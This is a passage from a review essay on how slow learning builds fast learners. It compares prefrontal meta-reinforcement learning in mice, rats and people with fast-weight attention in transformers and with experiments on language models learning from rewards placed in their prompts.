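The mice and the networks solved the task somewhat differently. The networks learned to alternate between sides regardless of reward, which takes advantage of water accumulating at a neglected spout. The mice showed no such tendency and mainly learned to pick the side with the higher probability of reward. The mice and the networks were therefore similar in their two kinds of learning and the apparent mechanisms behind them, but not in the strategies they learned.

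In seven other mice, the team followed groups of orbitofrontal neurons over weeks and tried to read three quantities from their activity: the value of the side just chosen, the sum of the two sides' values and the difference between them. Because values and neural activity can both drift slowly and so appear related by chance, the team compared changes from one trial to the next. As training went on, the chosen value and the sum became easier to read in both the mice and the networks, but the difference, which should determine the choice, became easier to read only in the networks. The pattern of activity that represented value also became more stable from session to session in both mice and networks, in step with their behavior.

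### Rats and people also change how they learn

If the outer loop produces a new learning algorithm, the same reward should affect prefrontal activity differently after training than before. In the preprint *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) report such a change in four rats.

The rats ran through a maze with three foraging patches, each with two reward ports. After one or two weeks on an ordinary version of the task, they began a version with a new rule. The chance of a reward at a patch fell each time a rat went back and forth between its two ports, and recovered only when the rat left for another patch. The best strategy was therefore to leave a good patch while it was still giving rewards and return later.

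At first, the rats stayed in a patch until it ran out. By the fifth to seventh day, they were leaving earlier, often straight after a reward. Sometimes they visited a poorer patch just once and returned to the best one, even if that visit was rewarded. A simple rule that repeats whatever has recently been rewarded wouldn't produce this behavior.

The team recorded between 70 and 500 neurons at a time in the medial prefrontal cortex and used their combined activity to estimate what the paper calls switch value, which is high when a rat has more to gain by leaving a patch than by staying. On the first day, a reward in a newly entered patch lowered this estimate because the patch looked better. In later sessions, the estimate rose despite the reward because each visit also used up the patch.

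The estimate also changed before the rat knew the outcome. When a rat returned to a patch it had left earlier, the estimate was now well below its level at departure, as though the patch had recovered. This reset became stronger with learning in three of the four rats. On average, individual neurons encoded value about as strongly as before, so the change was mainly in how the activity of the whole population developed over time.

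This is the best evidence so far that experience changes the updating rule and not just the values it produces. But the team only recorded these neurons, so the medial prefrontal cortex could be computing the updates or receiving them from somewhere else. Sun and colleagues interpret their findings as support for slow learning in synapses and fast learning in activity, but acknowledge that they didn't examine synapses directly.

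There is similar behavioral evidence in people. In *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, Simoens, Braem and colleagues (2026) had 50 people play a fishing game, then repeated the experiment with 53 others in a brain scanner. A boat took the player to one of six places around an island, where the player dropped a cage and then saw where a group of crabs emerged. The learning rate is the fraction of the distance toward the crabs that the player moves the cage for the next attempt, so moving it all the way means a learning rate of 1.

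How far to move depends on the place. The center of a group of crabs varies from visit to visit, with standard deviation σ_p, and individual sightings scatter around that center, with standard deviation σ_s. The best learning rate after the first sighting is

α = σ_p²/(σ_p² + σ_s²).

In two of the places, σ_p was three times σ_s, so the best rate was 0.9. In two others, σ_s was three times σ_p and the best rate was 0.1, and in the remaining two the best rate was 0.5. The best rate falls after each sighting because the player knows more about where the center is. In the first two places, for example, it drops from 0.9 to about 0.47 after one more sighting.

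The game was designed so that players couldn't identify the type of place from their first error. First sightings had the same overall spread around the middle of the screen in places where the best learning rate was 0.9 as in places where it was 0.1, so any difference in how far people moved after the first sighting must have come from earlier visits. People did move farther in the places that called for a high rate, and in the larger experiment this difference clearly grew over the session. They also lowered their learning rate during each visit, so they were adapting on two timescales, though not optimally. Their rates settled at around 0.3, while the ideal learner's would have kept falling toward zero.

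The scans showed that activity patterns in the central orbitofrontal cortex came to reflect the learning rate each place required. These patterns appeared when players arrived, before they had any feedback. It isn't clear whether the patterns represent the learning rate itself or the statistics of the place that make that rate appropriate.

Players also saw exactly where the crabs had been, so they were learning from the correct answer, as Hochreiter's early networks did. This makes the game better evidence that people learn what learning rate to use than evidence about learning from reward.

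Neither the rat experiment nor the human one showed whether the fast learning happens in neural activity or at synapses. Recordings of firing show what neurons compute but not whether their connections have just changed, and brain scans are even less direct because they measure blood flow. Simoens and colleagues say their study couldn't locate either the fast or the slow learning, and they rely on the mouse experiment for that part of their interpretation.

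### Working memory as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation for much of people's fast learning is that they remember what happened. Someone who pressed a button and won can hold that fact in working memory, the small amount of information kept available for current use, and press the button again. This does not require a special learning algorithm built by earlier training on related tasks.

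In 2012, Anne Collins and Michael Frank published an experiment that separated working memory from gradual learning. People learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each picture, in blocks of two to six pictures. They learned more slowly when a block had more pictures, and they did worse when more time had passed since they last saw the same picture. Both effects fit working memory, which holds few items and loses them over time. If people had learned each picture's key gradually from its own rewards, their progress on a picture would have depended only on how often they had seen it.

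Collins and Frank explained the results with two systems that learn side by side. The slow one uses the prediction-error rule described earlier. Working memory stores the latest outcome completely and then gradually loses it. In a common version of the model, the probability of choosing a key is

P(key) = w·P_memory(key) + (1 − w)·P_slow(key),

and w is proportional to K/n when the number of pictures n exceeds the memory's capacity K. For a person with a capacity of three, working memory counts half as much with six pictures as it does with three. A model without working memory has to attribute all learning to the slow system and therefore makes that system look faster than it is.

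Collins's later work suggests that the two systems interfere with each other. In 2018, she reported that people learned associations from small sets more easily than those from large sets but remembered them less well after a delay. She proposed that working memory already predicts the reward, which leaves a smaller prediction error for the slow system to learn from. In 2025, she suggested that the slow system may work more like a habit, strengthening whatever response a person makes, whether or not it is rewarded. On this view, working memory accounts for people's sensitivity to outcomes.

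Working memory and meta-reinforcement learning overlap, since a recurrent network that holds recent rewards in its activity has a kind of working memory. Prefrontal firing is the obvious place to look for both. But in the prefrontal theory, slow learning creates the fast algorithm and adapts it to the tasks the animal has met, whereas in Collins and Frank's model, the fast system is there from the beginning and competes with the slow one for control of behavior.

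An experiment could train two groups of people on different families of tasks and then give both the same new task, with few enough options for anyone to remember. One group might train on bandits with linked arms and the other on bandits with independent arms, as the simulated networks did. If the groups then learn differently after the same outcomes and with the same memory load, their experience must have shaped the fast process, because a plain memory for recent outcomes would work the same way in both groups. Increasing the number of pictures wouldn't answer the question, because any network with a limited number of units also has limited capacity.

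Another test would interfere with slow learning and later examine fast learning. Fast learning should suffer if the prefrontal theory is right, because it never developed properly, but it should be mostly unharmed if it relies on a ready-made working memory. The experiment on untrained mice came close to this test. Blocking plasticity left the mice less sensitive to recent rewards weeks later, which favors the prefrontal theory. The change in how the rats' neurons responded to reward also favors it.

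However, neither result excludes a mixed account in which the brain has a built-in working memory and gradually learns how to use it. A mouse might always be able to remember its last few drops of water but need training to learn that they predict the next one. If reward drives that training, this account is hard to distinguish from meta-reinforcement learning. The disagreement would then be about how much of the fast process is learned. Human experiments are poorly suited to answering that because adults bring decades of experience to them.

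### Tests of the dopamine predictions

On the theory that Wang and colleagues proposed, a trained animal can learn from reward without further dopamine-driven changes to its prefrontal synapses.

The most relevant evidence on this point comes from Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*. They trained mice on a version of the two-step task with an upper and a lower reward port in place of the two rooms. When one port gave rewards 80% of the time, the other gave them 20% of the time, so a reward at the upper port was also evidence that the lower port was currently less likely to give one.

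The mice's dopamine signals reflected this relationship. After a reward at the upper port, the signal was smaller if the next trial led to the lower port. Bromberg-Martin's monkeys had shown the same kind of inference. The mice's choices were ambiguous, because two quite different models, one using inference and one using a form of planning, fitted them about equally well.

The team then activated or inhibited dopamine neurons just as a mouse found out whether it had won. Neither intervention affected the mouse's later choices, although real rewards had a strong effect on them. This finding fits the prefrontal theory. On the standard account, extra dopamine should have acted like an extra reward and made the mouse more likely to repeat its choice.

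The mouse result from Blanco-Pozo and colleagues fits less well with the theory's suggestion that dopamine might also carry information about the latest reward to the prefrontal network. In the simulation of Stopper's rats, false dopamine signals shifted the network's choices even with fixed weights, but the mice showed no such shift. The taste of the reward may have given the mice all the information they needed, but it is not clear why the rats behaved differently.

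Blanco-Pozo and colleagues also reproduced their findings with a network that learns differently from Wang's. Its simulated cortex learns by predicting what it will observe next, and so comes to track which port is better. Dopamine trains only the simulated basal ganglia, which learn what to do in each situation. Like Wang's, this model has slow learning in weights and fast inference in cortical activity. But reward prediction errors don't train its cortex, so the cortex's training is closer to the pretraining of a language model.

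Some evidence supports the prediction that the prefrontal cortex shapes the dopamine signal. *The Medial Prefrontal Cortex Shapes Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors under State Uncertainty* (Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida, 2018) compared a task in which a reward always followed a cue with one in which it followed on 90% of trials. In the uncertain task, an animal still waiting for its reward has to infer whether any is coming. Inactivating the medial prefrontal cortex altered the dopamine responses in that task but not in the certain one. Yuji Takahashi and colleagues had reported in 2011 that changes in dopamine firing related to expectation depend on the orbitofrontal cortex. Both results are consistent with the theory, but equally so with the rival models in which prefrontal areas only infer the state of the task and pass it on.

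The prefrontal cortex may not be the only source of the information about task structure in dopamine signals. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* (2024) found that dopamine release in mice playing a two-armed bandit also reflected inference about the task's hidden state, and traced that inference to the hippocampus, a region better known for its role in memory. If the hippocampus supplies much of this information, damage to the prefrontal cortex might weaken the part of the dopamine signal that reflects task structure without eliminating it.

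Nobody appears to have tested the prediction that disrupting dopamine early in training impairs structure-sensitive behavior. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues manipulated dopamine in animals that already knew the task, when, according to the theory, it should matter least. A proper test would disrupt dopamine bursts from the first sessions, keep the animals motivated enough to do the task, and record prefrontal activity as well as behavior. If dopamine trains the cortex, the disruption should prevent its neurons from developing signals that track the task's hidden state. If the cortex learns by prediction, those signals should appear even though the animals haven't learned to act on them.

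## Fast changes at synapses

In the prefrontal theory, fast learning happens in neural activity because synapses change too slowly to matter within a single task. But some synaptic changes take only seconds, and the light that Hattori and colleagues used on trained mice would not have blocked all of them. One of the unblocked changes could store a record of a mouse's latest rewards.

### Place fields that form in a single lap

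Some neurons in the hippocampus fire only when an animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. In 2017, Katie Bittner and colleagues reported that one or a few plateau potentials, which are long, strong voltage changes that let calcium into a cell, could give a place field to a cell that had none. They recorded from cells in CA1, a region of the hippocampus, while mice ran on a treadmill, and injected current to produce the plateaus. According to *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis*, the new field covers places the mouse passes within a few seconds before or after the plateau.

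The timing was surprising because, in traditional experiments, a synapse changes only if the neurons on both sides of it are active within tens of milliseconds of each other. Cone and Shouval (2021), in *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, explain the longer window with eligibility traces. Each active synapse keeps a temporary chemical mark for a few seconds, and a plateau turns the marks into changes in strength. A faster mouse covers more ground in those seconds, so its new field should be wider. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* reports this relationship in fields that formed without injected current. The cells had been silent for about 23 laps on average before they abruptly acquired a field in a single lap.

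Researchers first inferred the synaptic changes from the cells' responses. Later experiments, described in *Rapid memory encoding in a recurrent network model*, stimulated the inputs to CA1 with light and showed the changes directly. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* found that a plateau strengthens weak inputs and weakens strong ones, so a second plateau close to an existing field can move the field to the location of the second plateau.

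This is good evidence that synapses can store something useful after a single event. But it comes from the hippocampus, where the change is triggered by a plateau rather than a reward prediction error. Input from the neighboring entorhinal cortex can produce this plateau. Nobody appears to have shown the same process in the prefrontal cortex during reward learning, and Hattori's trained mice provide some evidence against it. *A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a profound deficit in this plasticity in mice with a mutation in CaMKII, the enzyme that Hattori's light blocked. If the orbitofrontal cortex relied on the same mechanism to learn from each reward, the light should have disrupted that learning in the trained mice, but it did not.

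### Short-term facilitation and silent memory

Synapses can also strengthen much more briefly. When a neuron fires several times in quick succession, calcium builds up in its terminals, and at some synapses each new spike then releases more transmitter. In 2008, Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed that this short-term facilitation could store working memory.

In the model, a spike releases a fraction u of the available transmitter. At rest u is 0.2, and each spike raises it by 0.2(1 − u), so four rapid spikes take it to about 0.67. It then decays toward its resting value with a time constant of 1.5 seconds, reaching 0.37 after 1.5 seconds and 0.22 after five. While u is high, the neurons that fired recently have the strongest connections with one another. A weak input to the whole network is then enough to make them fire again, even if it carries no information about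 what to remember. This firing raises u again, so the network can hold an item with only occasional bursts and remain silent in between.

The prefrontal cortex has suitable synapses, as Yun Wang and colleagues showed in 2006 when they found facilitating connections in slices of ferret medial prefrontal cortex. Researchers disagree about whether the brain uses them as a memory. In 2016, Nathan Rose and colleagues asked people to remember two items but attend to only one. Brain recordings showed no trace of the unattended item until a magnetic pulse to the head briefly brought it back, which suggested that the brain had stored the item without ongoing activity. Sebastian Schneegans and Paul Bays then simulated a network that relied entirely on sustained firing, and found that a remembered item could fade from simulated brain scans and reappear in much the same way. The activity may therefore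 continue at a level too weak for a scanner to detect.

Recordings from individual neurons provide stronger evidence. In 2024, Matthew Panichello and colleagues published recordings from large groups of neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task. The firing reflected the remembered item only intermittently. During the gaps, firing rates fell to their resting level, but correlations between neurons still carried information about the item. This favors a mixture of firing and synaptic storage, although correlations are only indirect evidence of synaptic storage.

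The monkeys, however, were remembering a cue, not learning from reward. Facilitation strengthens whichever synapses have just been active, whether or not a reward follows, so a network that learned this way would have to store the outcome along with the choice, which seems possible. Facilitation might also help explain why Hattori's mice still used their reward history after several seconds of silencing, since blocking CaMKII wouldn't prevent it. But with the time constant in Mongillo's model, little facilitation would remain after five seconds without firing.

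### The time window for dopamine

In the standard account, dopamine must strengthen the synapses that led to a reward, even though the reward arrives after they were active. In 2014, Sho Yagishita and colleagues measured how long this delay can be in slices of the mouse nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. They used a laser to release the transmitter glutamate at single spines, the small bumps on a dendrite where synapses sit, while making the neuron fire. They then triggered dopamine release at various delays. Spines grew only when dopamine arrived between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the glutamate.

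Dopamine can act only within those two seconds, but the resulting change lasts much longer. A synapse that grew after each rewarded choice could therefore contribute to learning within a session. The nucleus accumbens also forms loops with the prefrontal cortex, so such changes could occur inside what the theory calls the prefrontal network.

Because these experiments used brain slices, they couldn't test whether larger spines alter an animal's next choice. In the mice that Blanco-Pozo and colleagues trained, extra dopamine at the time of the outcome didn't affect later choices, so this kind of strengthening probably didn't guide the mice from trial to trial. The timing may also differ in the prefrontal cortex, which has few of the transporters that remove dopamine. Dopamine therefore lingers there for longer, which makes it a poor guide to which synapses were active a second ago. It remains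 to be shown whether the same window exists there during reward learning.

### Metaplasticity and changing learning rates

People learn faster when payoffs are volatile, and Wang's simulated network did too, with its weights fixed. Synapses could produce the same effect through metaplasticity, in which a synapse's readiness to change depends on its history. In 2017, Shiva Farashahi, Alireza Soltani and colleagues proposed a model in which rewards control metaplasticity.

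Suppose that a strong synapse can be in a labile or a stable state. After an unrewarded choice, it weakens with probability 0.4 if it is labile and 0.05 if it is stable, while repeated rewards move it toward the stable state. After a long run of rewards, perhaps 90% of the strong synapses are stable, and one failure weakens 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 8.5% of them. If frequent reversals have left only 20% stable, the same failure weakens 33%. The learning rate has risen fourfold although no circuit has calculated how volatile the payoffs are. (The numbers are only an illustration, and the published model has more states.)

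Farashahi and colleagues confirmed some of the model's predictions in monkeys' choices, but they inferred the synaptic mechanism from behavior. The evidence for reward-dependent metaplasticity in the prefrontal cortex is still indirect. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty*, Woo, Balaji and Soltani (2025) offer a way to detect metaplasticity without fitting a model to the choices. They measured how much the last outcome reduces uncertainty about whether an agent will repeat its choice, and showed that simulated learners with metaplasticity produce a recognizable pattern. Finding this pattern in an animal would show that its learning rate depends on its history, but not that synaptic changes are the cause, because a recurrent network with fixed weights can also change its learning rate.

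### Attention as a matrix of fast weights

Connections in artificial networks can also change within a task. In a fast-weight network, one part with ordinary trained weights calculates changes to another part's connections as each input arrives. In 1981, Christoph von der Malsburg suggested that connections could change rapidly, and in the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber designed networks that learn how to make the changes. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that a simplified form of the attention in transformers is mathematically equivalent to a fast-weight network.

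In attention, the match between the current query q and a token's key kᵢ determines how much that token's value vᵢ counts. The match is the dot product kᵢ·q, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Ordinary attention then applies a softmax, which exponentiates the matches and divides them by their total so that they sum to one. Without that step, the output is

y = Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q = Wq.

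The product vkᵀ is a matrix in which the entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v times the b-th number of k. The keys and values now appear only in the sum W, which starts at zero and gains one such product with each token:

W(t) = W(t−1) + v(t)k(t)ᵀ.

Take two tokens. The first has key (1, 0) and value (2, 1), and the second has key (0, 1) and value (0, 3). The first product puts 2 and 1 in the first column of W, and the second puts 0 and 3 in the second column:

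| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 3 |

For a query of (1, 0.5), attention finds a match of 1 with the first key and 0.5 with the second, so its output is 1 × (2, 1) + 0.5 × (0, 3) = (2, 2.5). Multiplying W by the query gives the same answer, with 2 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 2 in the first row and 1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 in the second. With the softmax, the two matches would become 0.62 and 0.38, and the output would be about (1.24, 1.76). No single matrix of this kind can reproduce that calculation for every query, because the softmax takes the exponential of each key's match with the query before combining them, so the network has to keep the keys separate.

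Researchers call the version without the softmax "linear attention" because its total computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. W also stays the same size as the text gets longer, whereas a key-value cache keeps growing. But memories in W interfere with each other. If each key is made of two numbers, at most two keys can be at right angles to each other, so a third token's value will mix with the others when the network retrieves it. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, say that standard transformers are still much better at precise retrieval.

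The update strengthens each connection in proportion to the signals on its two sides, much like a classic idea about synapses. Irie and Gershman suggest a possible biological version, which they describe as speculative. The fast weights would correspond to AMPA receptors, which carry most of the rapid signal across excitatory synapses and can change within seconds. The values would correspond to calcium levels in the receiving neuron. These levels depend mainly on NMDA receptors, which usually change more slowly. Irie and Gershman also propose comparing the training of the slow weights to evolution and the fast-weight updates to learning during an animal's life. In the prefrontal theory, by contrast, the slow process is the animal's own learning over weeks.

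### The delta rule

Adding products has an obvious flaw. If the same key and value arrive twice, the network stores twice the value. Schlag and colleagues replaced the addition with the delta rule, which first looks up what W currently gives for the new key and then corrects only the difference:

W(t) = W(t−1) + η[v(t) − W(t−1)k(t)]k(t)ᵀ.

The bracket is a prediction error, and η is a learning rate. Suppose a key of length 1 stands for a tone and the value 10 for ten drops of juice. With η = 0.1, the stored amount rises from 0 to 1 after the first tone and to 1.9 after the second, matching the monkey's expectation in the opening section. With η = 1, it rises to 10 after the first tone. Repeating the pair then leaves it at 10, whereas simple addition would raise it to 20. The network calculates a new η for each token, so it can learn quickly from some tokens and almost ignore others.

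The delta rule's error is a reward prediction error only if the value represents reward. In a language model, the trained weights determine what the keys and values contain, and most of these will have nothing to do with reward. The delta rule lets a model correct its memory efficiently, but it doesn't by itself produce goal-directed behavior. Whether a model uses it to learn from scores has to be tested separately.

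The rule can also reverse a stored value repeatedly, which plain addition can't. If η can be as large as 2, a token with the value 0 turns a stored 1 into 1 + 2(0 − 1) = −1, and the next such token turns it back. A network can use this to track whether the number of switches so far is odd or even, which is all an agent needs to know when two options swap at every signal. Irie and Gershman report that several fast-weight designs whose memory can only accumulate or decay fail on tasks of this type.

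Some large language models now use the delta rule. Gated DeltaNet, a popular form, multiplies W by a number between 0 and 1 before each correction so that old contents fade. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention, a variant with finer control over forgetting, and released a 48-billion-parameter model that combines it with ordinary attention. They report that the model outperformed a full-attention version trained with the same recipe and needed up to 75% less key-value cache.

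Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model from February 2026, uses Gated DeltaNet. SemiAnalysis reports that it has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each gated attention layer, so 45 of its 60 layers are fast-weight layers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, as do 69 layers of K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November.

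All of these models keep some softmax attention, and their linear and softmax layers seem to work together. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in hybrid models, linear attention helps build the query and softmax attention retrieves the answer. A fast-weight matrix can therefore influence which earlier token the model retrieves, as well as store information.

### Where the line between weights and activations falls

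When a hybrid model processes a list of scored attempts, its trained weights stay fixed while its fast weights, W, change with every token. It would pass the frozen-weights test, but whether its learning took place "in activations" would be partly a matter of labeling. The network multiplies its inputs by W, as it does with connection strengths, but computes W from the current context, as it does with activations.

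For linear attention, the two descriptions are interchangeable. A program could store the keys and values as a list or add them up in W, and the model would write the same text apart from rounding errors, so no behavioral test could reveal which method the program used. The useful questions are how quickly a trace forms, how long it lasts and what removes it.

| Store | How quickly it changes | When it goes |
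|---|---|---|
| Short-term facilitation | Within a burst of spikes | Fades over seconds without new firing |
| Synapses onto a CA1 place cell | After one or a few plateaus | Can remain until later plasticity changes it |
| Key-value cache | With each token | When the context is deleted |
| Fast-weight matrix | With each token | Decays, is corrected, or goes with the context |
| Trained weights | Over many training batches | Only with further training |

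Brain researchers face the same problem, because synaptic facilitation in the prefrontal cortex might store information about an animal's recent rewards. If it does, the claim that fast learning runs in neural activity alone is wrong, but the more general claim that slow learning builds a fast learner could still be right. Hattori's experiments support the general claim. Blocking plasticity in every session slowed untrained mice in learning to use their recent rewards, but blocking it in expert mice had no detectable effect.

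Language models still differ from animals in how long fast changes last. A transformer's cache disappears when its context is deleted, and so does a fast-weight matrix, which starts again from zero with the next text. Companies can save these states, and Kimi (2026) reports that over 90% of the input to its service in coding work is already cached. But a saved state only lets the model skip processing the same text again, and it has no effect on a conversation that begins differently.

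A synaptic change may outlast the task that caused it and can affect a mouse's choices in the next session, even choices unrelated to the original reward. A researcher can run the same language model with and without a record of its rewards, and be sure that both runs start from the same weights, but has no equally simple way to remove a synaptic change from a mouse between sessions.

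## Language models given rewards in the prompt

If changing only the rewards in a language model's context changes its choices by more than their usual random variation, the rewards caused the change. Early experiments of this kind found that language models learned poorly from reward. Later ones reported large gains, but some of these may have other explanations.

### Early bandit experiments

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the same kind of bandit task used with the simulated prefrontal network. In the main version, one of five buttons paid off with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. The prompt described the task and listed the model's earlier choices and their rewards. After the model named a button, a program drew the reward at random and added the choice and reward to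 the list for the next prompt.

With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 played 20 games of 500 rounds. In more than 60% of them, it tried the best button a handful of times and then never again. A greedy player, which tries each button once and then always picks the one with the highest average reward so far, makes the same mistake. The best button has a 0.4 probability of giving no reward on its first try, and the probability that at least one of the others gives a reward is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 0.87. If both happen, the best button's average is zero and the rewarded button's average will always stay above zero, so the greedy player never goes back to the best button. It abandons the best button in this way in about 35% of its games.

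Only one combination of model and prompt worked well. GPT-4 earned about as much as Thompson sampling when the prompt included a hint to explore, an instruction to reason in writing before answering, and a program's summary of the number of presses and average reward for each button in place of the raw list. When given the raw list, GPT-4 failed again, so it needed the program to do part of the learning. Wang's networks kept their own record of past rewards, but they had first been trained on 20,000 bandits.

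Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran most of the GPT-4 prompts for only ten games of 100 rounds each, because every round requires a query. Ten games were too few to compare total rewards reliably, so they mainly counted how often a model abandoned the best button or kept spreading its choices evenly until the end of the game.

Two other studies from 2024 fitted psychological models of human learning to the choices of language models. Johannes Schubert and colleagues found that language models learned more from outcomes that were better than expected than from worse ones, as people often do. This makes a learner too optimistic. If an option gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the learning rate is 0.3 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.1 for worse ones, the expectation settles around 0.75 instead of 0.5. The bias reversed when the language models learned about options they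 had not chosen. Networks trained by meta-reinforcement learning showed similar patterns, so the bias need not come from imitating human text.

William Hayes and colleagues found that language models valued a reward relative to the alternatives shown with it. A learner with this bias might prefer the better option from one pair, with a reward of 20, to the worse option from another pair, with a reward of 30. People show the same bias. A simple reinforcement learning model with relative values described the language models' choices well, but this doesn't show that a language model calculates prediction errors internally.

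### Sorting messages by trial and error

In a bandit task, a player can do well by repeating actions that were rewarded before. Monea and colleagues used tasks in which every input is new, such as sorting the bank messages described in the opening section. The prompt for each message includes some of the model's earlier answers and whether each was correct. Every 500 messages, the team tested the model on messages it had not practiced on.

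The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 improved from 6.2% correct to 72.2%. Across five sorting tasks, it gained 29 to 68 percentage points, and the similarly sized Llama 3.1 gained 29 to 74. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 were generally more accurate than smaller ones.

These gains came from prompts that contained only correct answers. When the team put every answer in the context, right or wrong, the models did not learn effectively. In the most reliable method, a program discarded the wrong answers and included each correct one with a probability of 0.1. The changing selection made the model's guesses more varied, which helped it find categories it had not yet tried.

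In that method, the program uses the rewards to choose which of the model's guesses to keep, so the model may not need to use the rewards itself. The record it sees is a list of messages with their correct categories, much like the worked examples in ordinary in-context learning, except that the model found the correct categories by trial and error. The model then imitates these examples.

This limits what we can conclude from the team's main control, in which removing or inverting the rewards eliminated nearly all the gain. Without rewards, the program can't discard wrong answers, and early accuracy is only about 6%, so a model that only copied examples would fail too. The control shows that the model and the program together depend on reward, but not that the model itself learns from it. Better evidence that it does comes from a version that kept the random selection but included wrong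 answers, labeled as wrong. The models still learned, though less well.

The team also replaced the category names with meaningless labels, so that a model couldn't guess a category from its name. On a task with 150 categories, Llama's accuracy rose from 0.8%, roughly chance, to 27.6%. Without rewards, it didn't improve. The models can therefore learn connections that their training could not have supplied, at least once the successes have been picked out for them.

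### Scored attempts at a single problem

The puzzles in the opening section, which ask for 24 from four numbers, come closer to a test of the model itself because Song and colleagues kept the failures in the context. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The first prompt gives the rules, five solved puzzles that show the format, and the puzzle to solve.
2. GPT-4.1 writes a solution, one arithmetic operation at a time.
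3. GPT-4.1, with a different prompt, scores each operation. The score is 3 if the remaining numbers can certainly still make 24, 1 if they probably can, and 0 if they can't.
4. A program writes each score beside its operation, after the word "Reward", and saves the attempt.
5. The next prompt contains all the saved attempts, the puzzle and a new instruction. On alternate rounds, the instruction asks for a solution completely different from the earlier ones or for one that earns higher rewards.

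In one attempt to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model first computed 9 + 10 = 19 and 19 − 13 = 6, which left 4 and 6. Both operations scored 3, since 4 × 6 = 24. The model then added 4 and 6 instead of multiplying them, which scored 0. A reader can tell from the scores that only the last operation needs to change.

GPT-4.1 solved 6% of the puzzles in a single attempt and 90% at some point in 50 rounds. It solved 84% when it chose in each round whether to try something different or build on its best attempts. Two earlier methods, in which the model writes comments on its previous attempts to improve the next one, reached 47% and 44%.

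GPT-4.1 gives itself the scores, so no information from outside the model enters this loop. The gain is possible because checking whether 4 and 6 can make 24 is easier than finding the whole solution. When the rewards came from outside, in a text simulation of science experiments, the advantage was smaller. GPT-4.1 mini's best attempts averaged 88 points out of 100, compared with 83 for the better of the two commenting methods and 75 for independent attempts.

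The advantage of scores over written comments also depends on the model. When allowed to reason at length before answering, Qwen3-32B solved 80% of a set of competition mathematics problems with scored attempts and 83% with written comments. A model that already checks its own work may gain less from a score.

### What the gain depends on

Besides imitating its earlier attempts, a model could improve over 50 rounds by getting lucky, avoiding what it has already tried, or following an instruction to do better. Experiments need a separate control for each of these explanations.

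| Control | What stays the same | Expected result if the model uses the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | Number of tries | The scored attempts do better |
| Scores removed | Attempts and instruction | The model improves less |
| Scores shuffled among attempts | Attempts, instruction and overall mix of scores | The model improves less |
| Scores inverted | Attempts and instruction | The model moves toward its worse answers |

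Luck does not explain the puzzle results, because independent attempts did much worse even with a perfect checker. The comparison isn't quite even, however, since the scored method gets feedback on each operation, while the checker tests only the finished answer.

The instruction to try something different might also have helped, because independent attempts often repeat one another. Song and colleagues tested this by showing GPT-4.1 its earlier attempts without scores and asking for a different one each time. It did significantly worse than with scores, even when they counted only the best attempt so far, so variety explains at most part of the gain.

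They also kept the instructions and set every score to zero, which again reduced performance. This is evidence against the model just following an instruction to improve. But zeros also mark the model's good attempts as failures, which could itself do harm. Shuffling the scores would be a cleaner test because it would keep the same scores but attach them to the wrong attempts. The team randomized scores only when they studied the model's internal attention, and did not report how well the model performed with them.

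Their most convincing experiment tested the model on information it could not have had. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write the abstracts. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, while 200 attempts made with a record of earlier attempts and their scores reached 0.59. The model did better with far fewer attempts, so it must have used the record to produce text that it would rarely have written otherwise. It may have learned something simple, though, because the reward doesn't penalize length and the model could have raised its score partly by writing longer abstracts.

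Together, these controls make it likely that GPT-4.1 and its smaller version use the scores in their context. This conclusion doesn't extend to language models in general, because the six models that Kwon and colleagues tested with falsified scores seem to have improved mainly by seeing their earlier attempts.

### Using a record and deciding what to try

A bandit player has to work out which option looks best so far and decide when to try another. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested these abilities separately. To test the first, they gave models a finished record of rewards for five buttons and asked which button had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often chose wrongly, especially when the record was long or the averages were close, but GPT-5 mini was always right.

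The older models' failures at bandit tasks were therefore partly failures of arithmetic, which also helps explain why GPT-4 needed a program to calculate the averages. Newer models no longer have that problem with five buttons, but they do worse when the best choice depends on the situation. In one text-based task, GPT-5.2 read a description of the items in a room and chose an action based on past rewards. It did significantly worse than linear regression, a basic statistical method that picked the best action 70% of the time even though it fits straight-line relationships and the true relationship was not a straight line.

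Harris and Slivkins also found that language models can help with exploration when there are too many options to try, such as every possible title for a scientific paper. The model can use what it already knows about titles to suggest a few sensible ones, and an ordinary bandit algorithm can then learn from reward which to choose.

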